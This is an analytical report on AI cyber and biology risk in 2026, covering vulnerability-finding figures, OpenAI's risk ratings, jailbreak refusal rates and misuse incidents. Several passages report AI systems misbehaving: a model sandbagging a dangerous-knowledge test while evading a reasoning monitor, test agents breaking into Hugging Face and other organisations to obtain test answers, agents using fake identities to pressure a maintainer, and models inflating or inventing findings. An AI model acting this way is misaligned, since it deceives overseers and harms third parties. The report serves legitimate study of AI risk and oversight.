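| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
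| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for VulnCheck, reached an even lower number using Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws the company has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the ledger had 5,276 findings, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries: 217 marked as fixed, another 4,866 marked as reported, and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report. On these figures, maintainers had fixed 4% of the flaws they knew about, compared with 12% on the dashboard's figures.

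Both numbers are Anthropic's, and the company doesn't explain the gap. The most likely reason is a delay in the ledger, which names the software behind a finding only after a disclosure window that gives users time to update. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted the projects behind all 202 findings then marked fixed, so their disclosure windows had presumably closed. A recently fixed flaw probably still appears in the ledger as only reported.

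If so, Garrity's most damaging claim is wrong. He wrote in November that only 15 more flaws had been fixed since September, but the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. He also took a sudden rise in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings. The rise therefore points to poor record-keeping at Anthropic rather than to outsiders finding the flaws first.

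Even 12% is low, partly because of timing. More than half of the reported findings had been added to the ledger since Garrity's September count, and the industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. Maintainers are also overloaded. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly.

Another bottleneck is reporting the findings to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of them after review. It says that it and its partners lack the capacity to report the rest. Some of those will be duplicates or bugs that maintainers wouldn't bother to fix, but Anthropic may know of thousands of real flaws that the maintainers are unaware of.

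Reporting faster would move the work of checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a free scanner for projects that want one, and the company has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all of them. By early November, curl's maintainers had published 34 reports from Anthropic and assessed 25 of them. Of those 25, they rejected 19 (76%) as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

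Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are real, but this figure covers only the 17% that outside firms have reviewed. It also counts flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix. These differences help explain the gap between Anthropic's figure and curl's. Curl is also an unusually hard test, because the fewer flaws a program has left, the larger the share of false alarms in any search of it.

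Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious its findings are. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic prioritizes reporting the findings that look worst, and these will include many that Claude overrated. Still, when nearly every flaw is rated high or critical, the ratings give a maintainer with limited time little help in deciding what to fix first.

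The ledger leaves out much of what Project Glasswing was set up to do. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox outnumber the 217 flaws the ledger marks as fixed. Companies can fix their own code quickly. In three weeks this spring, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. The ledger therefore covers the slowest part of the work. It also can't show whether anyone has installed a fix, so in that respect even 629 may be too high.

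Careful checking seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search of open-source projects in which every finding is tested and every report includes proof. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Checking 38,000 findings this way would be hard.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

People who expect AI to help defenders more than attackers point out that defenders can look for flaws first. A company can search its own source code before releasing a program, sometimes with a model that attackers can't get. A program also contains a limited number of flaws, and once a maintainer has fixed one properly, no attacker can use it against an updated system. Anthropic expects models to eventually make software much safer, but warns of a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly.

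Those who expect attackers to gain more reply that an attacker needs only one unpatched system. If a company has 200 servers and each has a 99% chance of getting an urgent update in time, the chance that at least one misses it is 87%. Updates can also break systems, so a hospital or a bank has good reason to test them first, which gives attackers days or weeks to exploit the flaw. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, found that flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

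Firefox is good evidence for the defenders, since Mozilla can find a flaw, fix it and send the new version to users without waiting for anyone else. Curl also supports them, because after years of audits and several rounds of AI scanning, the flaws its maintainers confirm are minor, as one would expect if a program can run out of serious flaws. But curl is small and exceptionally well maintained, and very large programs that change every week may never run out of them.

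Garrity's finding that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic fits this view too, although he presented it as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number is about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in 20. A successful project would also produce a low number, because a flaw that maintainers fix before any attacker hears of it will never appear in the records of exploited flaws.

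The evidence on speed favours attackers. Maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported to them, and attackers are using more flaws each month than they did in 2025. Epoch AI's review also suggests an advantage for attackers, because Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders can use a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but they could often fix the flaw without one.

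Early access helps defenders only while attackers lack a comparable model, and OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra can find zero-days too. The delay is riskier because other people may find the same flaws. As of September, 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger had been fixed before the company reported them, which suggests that other people had found some of them independently, as an attacker could have.

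Whether defenders benefit probably depends on who controls the update. A browser maker that can fix its own code and update most users within days should benefit, but a small firm that relies on a volunteer's code and updates it twice a year is likely to be worse off until that code has few serious flaws left.

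## How developers decide that a model is dangerous

AI companies use test scores, outsiders' reports and experts' opinions to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is a good example, because the company announced each step and gave the model the highest cyber rating on its scale.

### From test scores to a verdict

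OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates a model High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". The company must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, because someone could steal or misuse the model before release, or the model could do damage by itself.

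OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a warning score that the company sets in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that the group needs more evidence, such as a laboratory trial or tests by outside specialists. It then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

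The group reaches its verdict by "holistic judgment" rather than by applying a formula to the scores, so it can discount a high score on a flawed test or act on a worrying result that no test was designed to catch. This flexibility is sensible because tests go out of date quickly, but it means outsiders can't work out from the scores what the verdict should have been.

OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on the model's ability, so a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. A failure would be even weaker evidence if the model underperformed on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. A monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded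 that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this. The experiment shows what the model can do when told to, and is not evidence that it underperforms unprompted.

### What "cannot rule it out" means

OpenAI said it rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold for cyber ability because, in its tests, the model couldn't carry out a whole attack by itself on a hardened target (one with deliberately strengthened defences). On 7 August it said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and on 1 September it said Astra met the threshold.

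When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous, it is describing its evidence more than the model. A developer with poor tests will have to say this more often than one with good tests, and a developer that ran no tests could say it about every model. The number of models given extra safeguards for this reason is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous models have become.

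Even a small chance that a model is dangerous can be a good reason to add safeguards. Suppose that safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. They are worth buying if the chance of that disaster is above 0.1%, so a developer should add them even if it thinks the model is almost certainly harmless. The decision to add them is therefore only weak evidence that the model has dangerous abilities.

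### The biology decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold for applying them was that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background with such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 met this threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for earlier models.

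OpenAI made a similar decision that July for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use tools. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution would treat it as High. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.

More than a year later, OpenAI still describes its biology rating as precautionary. GPT-6 Astra passed the warning score on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI said that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. OpenAI took only 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer on Astra's cyber rating, probably mainly because a test on real software takes hours or days, while a trial with novices takes months.

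### The thresholds for new biological weapons

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology and chemistry if it can help an expert "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the US government's most dangerous class. It also reaches that level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. The second condition concerns autonomy more than novelty, because it covers some existing threats as well as new ones.

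Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model reached the higher threshold if it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, "such as by novel weapons design". Anthropic has since reworded this threshold.

OpenAI had not placed any model at Critical in biology by December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol as High. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon, which likewise puts that model below Anthropic's higher threshold.

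These verdicts are less certain than they may sound, because OpenAI is still working out what to measure. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to identify the obstacles to creating a new threat. The list they helped produce ranges from having original ideas to automating a laboratory. OpenAI's four current tests for Critical mostly cover one item on the list, the design work, and don't directly measure whether a model can think of a new threat.

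### The evidence against GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced a conclusion the company had reached the night before. OpenAI began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. After other models attacked Hugging Face, the company had already begun tightening security and had paused some training.

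OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September with the Critical rating. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every level of severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for entire attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

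OpenAI didn't say which condition Astra had met, but its plain-language summary refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which matches the first condition.

Part of the evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working exploits. A model gets full marks for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated, because information about the flaws might have been in the model's training data. In one case, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different old flaw and used that instead.

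OpenAI therefore built a new test of 20 serious flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. It reported that Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered two zero-days during the test. OpenAI gave no score, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog, puts Astra's score at 39.0% and treats the drop from 100% on the first test as a sign that the first test no longer measured much.

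That drop may be smaller than it looks, because the two scores may measure success differently. If 39% is the success rate of single attempts and all the flaws were equally hard to exploit, a model with five attempts at each would exploit about 92% of them. If some flaws were much harder than others, it would exploit fewer.

The tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised are more convincing. The experts gave the model a goal and checked its work, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer it. The model broke into a hardened browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. The model needed 12 more hours to break into the public version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The model used previously unknown flaws, so it can't have taken them from its training data.

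Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven "elite" challenges. Seven challenges are too few to show much, but the contrast with OpenAI's own tests suggests that the results depend a lot on what counts as "hardened". OpenAI reasonably withheld the names and settings of its targets to protect their users, so outsiders cannot tell whether those targets were easier than Irregular's.

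The word "many" is also open to interpretation. One browser and one operating system are not many, but Irregular also reported successful attacks on phones and cloud databases. The rating was a judgement that these examples would generalise.

Later evidence suggests that the judgement was right. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in AISI's Zero Energy test and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, which fits OpenAI's ratings of the two models. Astra's success is also the best public evidence on the second condition, despite the setup error.

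### The safeguards, and the other 8.5%

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, added automated filters that can block an answer, and set stricter limits for accounts that looked risky. Another system monitors for signs that the model is doing something its user didn't ask for, and can pause the work.

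OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders it had vetted, under a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write exploits to prove that flaws were real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The protection therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets people and how well they secure their accounts. The dangers OpenAI plans for include the takeover of a trusted account.

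The restrictions also stop some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses, as Axios points out in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model for vulnerability research, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

OpenAI also published how often two models refused cyber requests on a set of "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

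The remaining 8.5% means that the model gave unsafe help on about one prompt in 12. It does not mean that one in 12 real attackers would succeed. AI systems wrote the prompts specifically to get past OpenAI's models, so the prompts are harder to refuse than most real requests. OpenAI also ran the test without its public filters, which would probably have blocked some of the unsafe answers. An attacker would also usually need much more than one unsafe answer to succeed.

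But attackers can try again. If every new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Attackers could raise their chances above 83% by learning from each refusal, but they could also lose an account if they keep using it for these attempts.

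Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models. In biology, Sol refused only 10.3% of the jailbreaks that sought the most dangerous help, but it responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests in a separate test that was not built to defeat it. Astra scored 98.2% and 99.8% on the same two tests. It is clearly better, but the size of the gain depends mostly on which prompts OpenAI uses.

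OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks before the release, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. These results suggest that Astra is hard to misuse, but a few weeks of searching can't rule out that someone will find a way.

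### Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule

In 2025 OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met "a Critical standard". It also expected to update its framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed an approach beyond the current framework and that it "will evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

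OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because it paused the riskiest work and strengthened its safeguards before making the rating official. Its announcement said the safeguards had to cover misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model, but it didn't set a measurable level of protection. OpenAI may have set one in its internal safeguards report, of which it publishes only a summary. Without a public standard, outsiders can't tell whether the company built its safeguards to meet a requirement or decided afterwards that they were enough.

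### How other developers' ratings compare

Ratings from different companies are hard to compare. On biology, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. OpenAI has only said that its models might offer such help. This could mean that Anthropic's model is more dangerous, that Anthropic tested more thoroughly, or that Anthropic is more willing to draw a conclusion from similar evidence.

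Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to models with dangerous hacking capabilities. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating and released it broadly two days later, but held back the model's most advanced functions. Readers can therefore learn little from the ratings alone about who could use which capabilities.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and uses lower alert levels to detect when a model is getting close to them. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the critical levels. That report predates everything Google released in 2026, so it isn't evidence of how the company's latest models compare with GPT-6.2 Astra.

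The top cyber rating is also becoming more common. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, as High for cyberattacks. Eight weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, according to EconoTimes. Safeguards that OpenAI designed for one flagship model now have to work across a range of products.

### Who checks the developers

Critics object that companies write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, while earning money from every release. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge for itself that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

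*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on the risk of losing control of a model. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a document explaining how its practices matched California's law and European rules. The complaint doesn't show that the Critical rating was wrong, but outsiders need these assessments to check a company's reasoning.

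Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and later in September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Both decisions presumably cost it money. A company that wanted to hide the danger would also have had little reason to give a model its highest rating, although such a rating also advertises the model's ability.

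Outside testers can find problems that the developer missed. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one group of dangerous biology requests when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so customers probably wouldn't have got the answers, but the fix restored a layer of protection.

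These testers depend on the company for early access and often have little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release for abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but couldn't complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. AISI published the Zero Energy results about three months after GPT-6 Astra came out. If OpenAI had rated the model too low, the Zero Energy test could have exposed the mistake, but not in time to prevent the release.

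Outsiders have also tested what these models can do much more thoroughly than they have tested the claim that the safeguards are sufficient. AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards off. The private firms and SecureBio tested parts of the safeguards, but OpenAI set the criteria for a serious jailbreak and made the final decision on whether the risk was low enough.

Developers' judgments are hardest to check for new biological weapons. If OpenAI or Anthropic one day reports that a model falls just short of the company's highest biological threshold, outsiders will be able to question the tests and the experts' reasoning, but they will probably be unable to run the experiment that would show whether the company is right.

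## Incidents and recorded misuse

Case reports describe what people have already done with AI models, or what AI agents have done without anyone asking them to, whereas tests and risk ratings predict what could happen once people use a model. One reliable report is enough to show that something is possible outside a test, but not to show how often it happens. If a developer describes two cases one year and ten the next, misuse may have grown, but the developer may also have gained customers, hired more investigators or decided to publish more.

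Most public accounts also come from an interested party. Developers hold the records of what their users asked for, and a developer that reports an attack also tells customers that its model is powerful and its security team is alert. Victims and governments often publish nothing. Security firms can count the security flaws that attackers use, about 1.4% of those recorded, but nobody has a comparable count of attacks in which AI made a difference.

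### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted the first reported large-scale cyberattack carried out by AI with little human involvement. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations in mid-September. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that some of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts.

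Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, more cautiously calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor. Its entry presumably relies on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Claude did 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, and this figure attracted the most attention. If it measures labour, the same team could have attacked five to ten times more targets than it could have without Claude. If it measures commands, it matters less, because a model can issue thousands of routine commands while a person makes the few decisions that determine the outcome. In this campaign, people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

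Anthropic acknowledged in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them.

Outside security specialists complained that Anthropic had named no victims and published none of the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack. Without those traces, other companies couldn't look for the same attackers in their own networks or check Anthropic's account. Some specialists also doubted that the model had added much to the ordinary hacking tools it ran. These objections don't show that the account is wrong, and it would be odd for Anthropic to invent a case in which its own safeguards failed. But the 80% to 90% figure comes from records that only Anthropic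 holds, so it deserves less confidence than the fact that the campaign took place.

### State and criminal cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It partly addresses the earlier complaint by including technical traces for several of the cyberattacks. The Russian case also has some outside support. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting on a known espionage group, and Microsoft had described one of the attackers' methods in July.

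| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | Organisations targeted | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Stole email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Took student data from an education company and found several unknown flaws in a security product |
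| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Many, with no total given | Took over a terabyte of data from one company, and data on about 200 business customers from another |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Got inside at least 14 |

The activist's campaign is the most surprising, because one person got into a third of the targets and also built a search site that exposed people linked to a political movement. Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled people. This claim about uplift rests on the investigators' judgement, since there is no comparison group of similar attackers who didn't use AI. Talented individuals broke into organisations long before language models existed. The claim is still plausible, because one person would have struggled to handle so much data and so many targets without AI.

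People kept control of the decisions they cared about most, such as whom to attack and how to profit from the stolen data. Anthropic also found that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. The degree of autonomy in an attack is therefore a poor guide to its damage.

According to Anthropic, none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. An attacker can still use a new flaw in a familiar way. The activist used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites. The Chinese-speaking group's search for flaws produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, although many of the flaws that models report turn out not to be real. By contrast, the AI-assisted attacks reported to the NCSC in Britain used only known weaknesses.

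All of these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but few people had access to Mythos, and some attackers may have gone unnoticed. Either way, the cases show what attackers achieved with models below the frontier.

These cases don't show what a typical attacker achieves, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. The company also sees only what happens on its own services. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer, so reports like Anthropic's will miss more misuse as open-weight models improve. Outsiders still have to rely on the company's account for most of these cases, and The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified".

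### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no malicious user. In July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been running an internal test of hacking ability on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, with their refusals reduced. The models attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

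*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agent obtained administrator rights on some internal systems at Hugging Face and could have altered private source code there. According to ITPro, Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Such changes would have spread the harm to the many developers who build on them. OpenAI later found that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

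Hugging Face stopped the activity, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Its investigators used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. They ran it on their own hardware, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in those records outside the company. OpenAI shut down the prototype, brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved.

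This incident is much better documented than the espionage campaign because both the victim and the developer have described it. The victim detected the break-in and disclosed it before OpenAI said anything publicly, which makes it hard to believe that it was a stunt to show off powerful models. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had wondered this about incidents like this one.

The case also provides some evidence of how models fare against a company with active defenders, which AISI's Zero Energy test left open. Hugging Face had a security team, and the models still got administrator control before the team stopped them. One case isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and Hugging Face may be easier or harder to attack than most companies, but the case makes it difficult to argue that models can only do this in simulations.

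OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its August statement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the incident and to early signs that Astra, which took no part in the attack, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI said the pause followed the incident and was meant to harden the training systems. The incident clearly contributed, but nobody outside the company can say whether OpenAI would have paused without it.

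As part of its response, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind, which was still on hold on 18 August. The company also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

### Other tests that reached real targets

On 30 July, just over a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that models it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three had not noticed. Three companies are too few to estimate how many attacks go undetected. But if the attacker had been a criminal, no developer would have told those two companies, and the break-ins might never have been recorded.

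On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted on the live internet against real people and organisations without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

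AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert, contacted the people affected, and worked with the code-sharing platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs weren't independent, which weakens the comparison. Most of the activity came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left online. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the 21% doesn't apply to the models that customers use. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents thought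 the situation was a fictional test.

A simulation can measure frequency better, because researchers can repeat it safely. In one that AISI published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

Nobody intended an attack in these incidents, which complicates the usual way of estimating cyber risk, starting with the number of people who want to attack someone. The agents were pursuing a test result, and the organisations running them were among the most safety-conscious in the field. These organisations also had the most capable models and permission to switch off the safeguards, so the danger from unintended attacks may be greatest before a model is released to the public.

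### What is known about biological and chemical plots

There is no confirmed public case of an AI model enabling anyone to make a biological or chemical weapon. The closest is a 2025 case in India, where police arrested a doctor accused of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told a reporter that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

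*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) explains that the doctor had not isolated the toxin by the time police stopped the plot. He had also used ordinary search engines, and OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already available online. The case shows that someone accused of planning such an attack consulted a chatbot, but not that the chatbot helped him more than a search engine would have. The paper also cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the same toxin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, so one would expect an attempt to fail with or without AI.

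In a lawsuit reported in November, a man in Charlotte alleges that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him, according to PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). The allegation is untested and concerns harm to one person. Even if a court accepts it, it would provide little evidence about weapons that could harm many people.

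Anthropic's September publication also describes five cases of dual-use biological research by working scientists who broke the company's access rules when they used its models. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the countries, institutions and techniques involved.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes five cases, but its headline overstates how much was blocked. Anthropic's filters blocked dangerous requests in one case, and in another they confined the researcher to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the other three, the models did much of what the scientists asked. One model drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. Anthropic banned accounts only after the models had given this help.

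The last two cases are the most relevant to new weapons, because both scientists used Claude to help design or modify toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic's filters deliberately let most of this through, because the company built them to stop novices from making known weapons. A filter that blocked all work on new toxins would also block the search for new medicines. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it had vetted. That seems right, because the company can't tell from a request alone what an expert plans to do with the answer.

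Anthropic also gave one figure that is close to a measure of frequency. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. The company said the cases were not evidence that an AI-assisted biological threat was imminent.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case means little

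Biological attacks are rare. The New York Times counts a few dozen since 1970, most of them fairly small. If there had been 36, or about one every 19 months, and chatbots had raised the rate by half since late 2022, the expected number of extra attacks over four years would be only 1.3, with a 28% chance of none.

The record is even less informative about whether AI has raised the risk of a major attack. If one had been expected once a century on average and AI had doubled the risk, there would still be a 92% chance of four years without an attack, compared with 96% if AI had made no difference.

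There may also be unpublished cases. Police and intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep a foiled plot secret, and Anthropic believes it was the first private company to publish evidence of possible biological misuse on its own platform. Safeguards may have stopped other attempts. A refused request leaves no weapon and usually leads to no arrest, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard worked or there was no threat to stop.

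The lack of cases is evidence against the strongest claims. If the chatbots of 2023 had made such weapons easy for anyone to produce, some of the people who wanted one would probably have succeeded by now. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which have been available for only a few months, or about expert groups, which might take years to develop a weapon and would try to hide it.

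### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a series of technology failures led many people to suspect a cyberattack. Microsoft's email and office tools stopped working on 11 November, and over the following days JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency also had problems. *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (Nield, 2026) called it the worst week for major outages in 13 years. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) described how US officials had to respond to speculation about everything from malicious actors to AI out of control.

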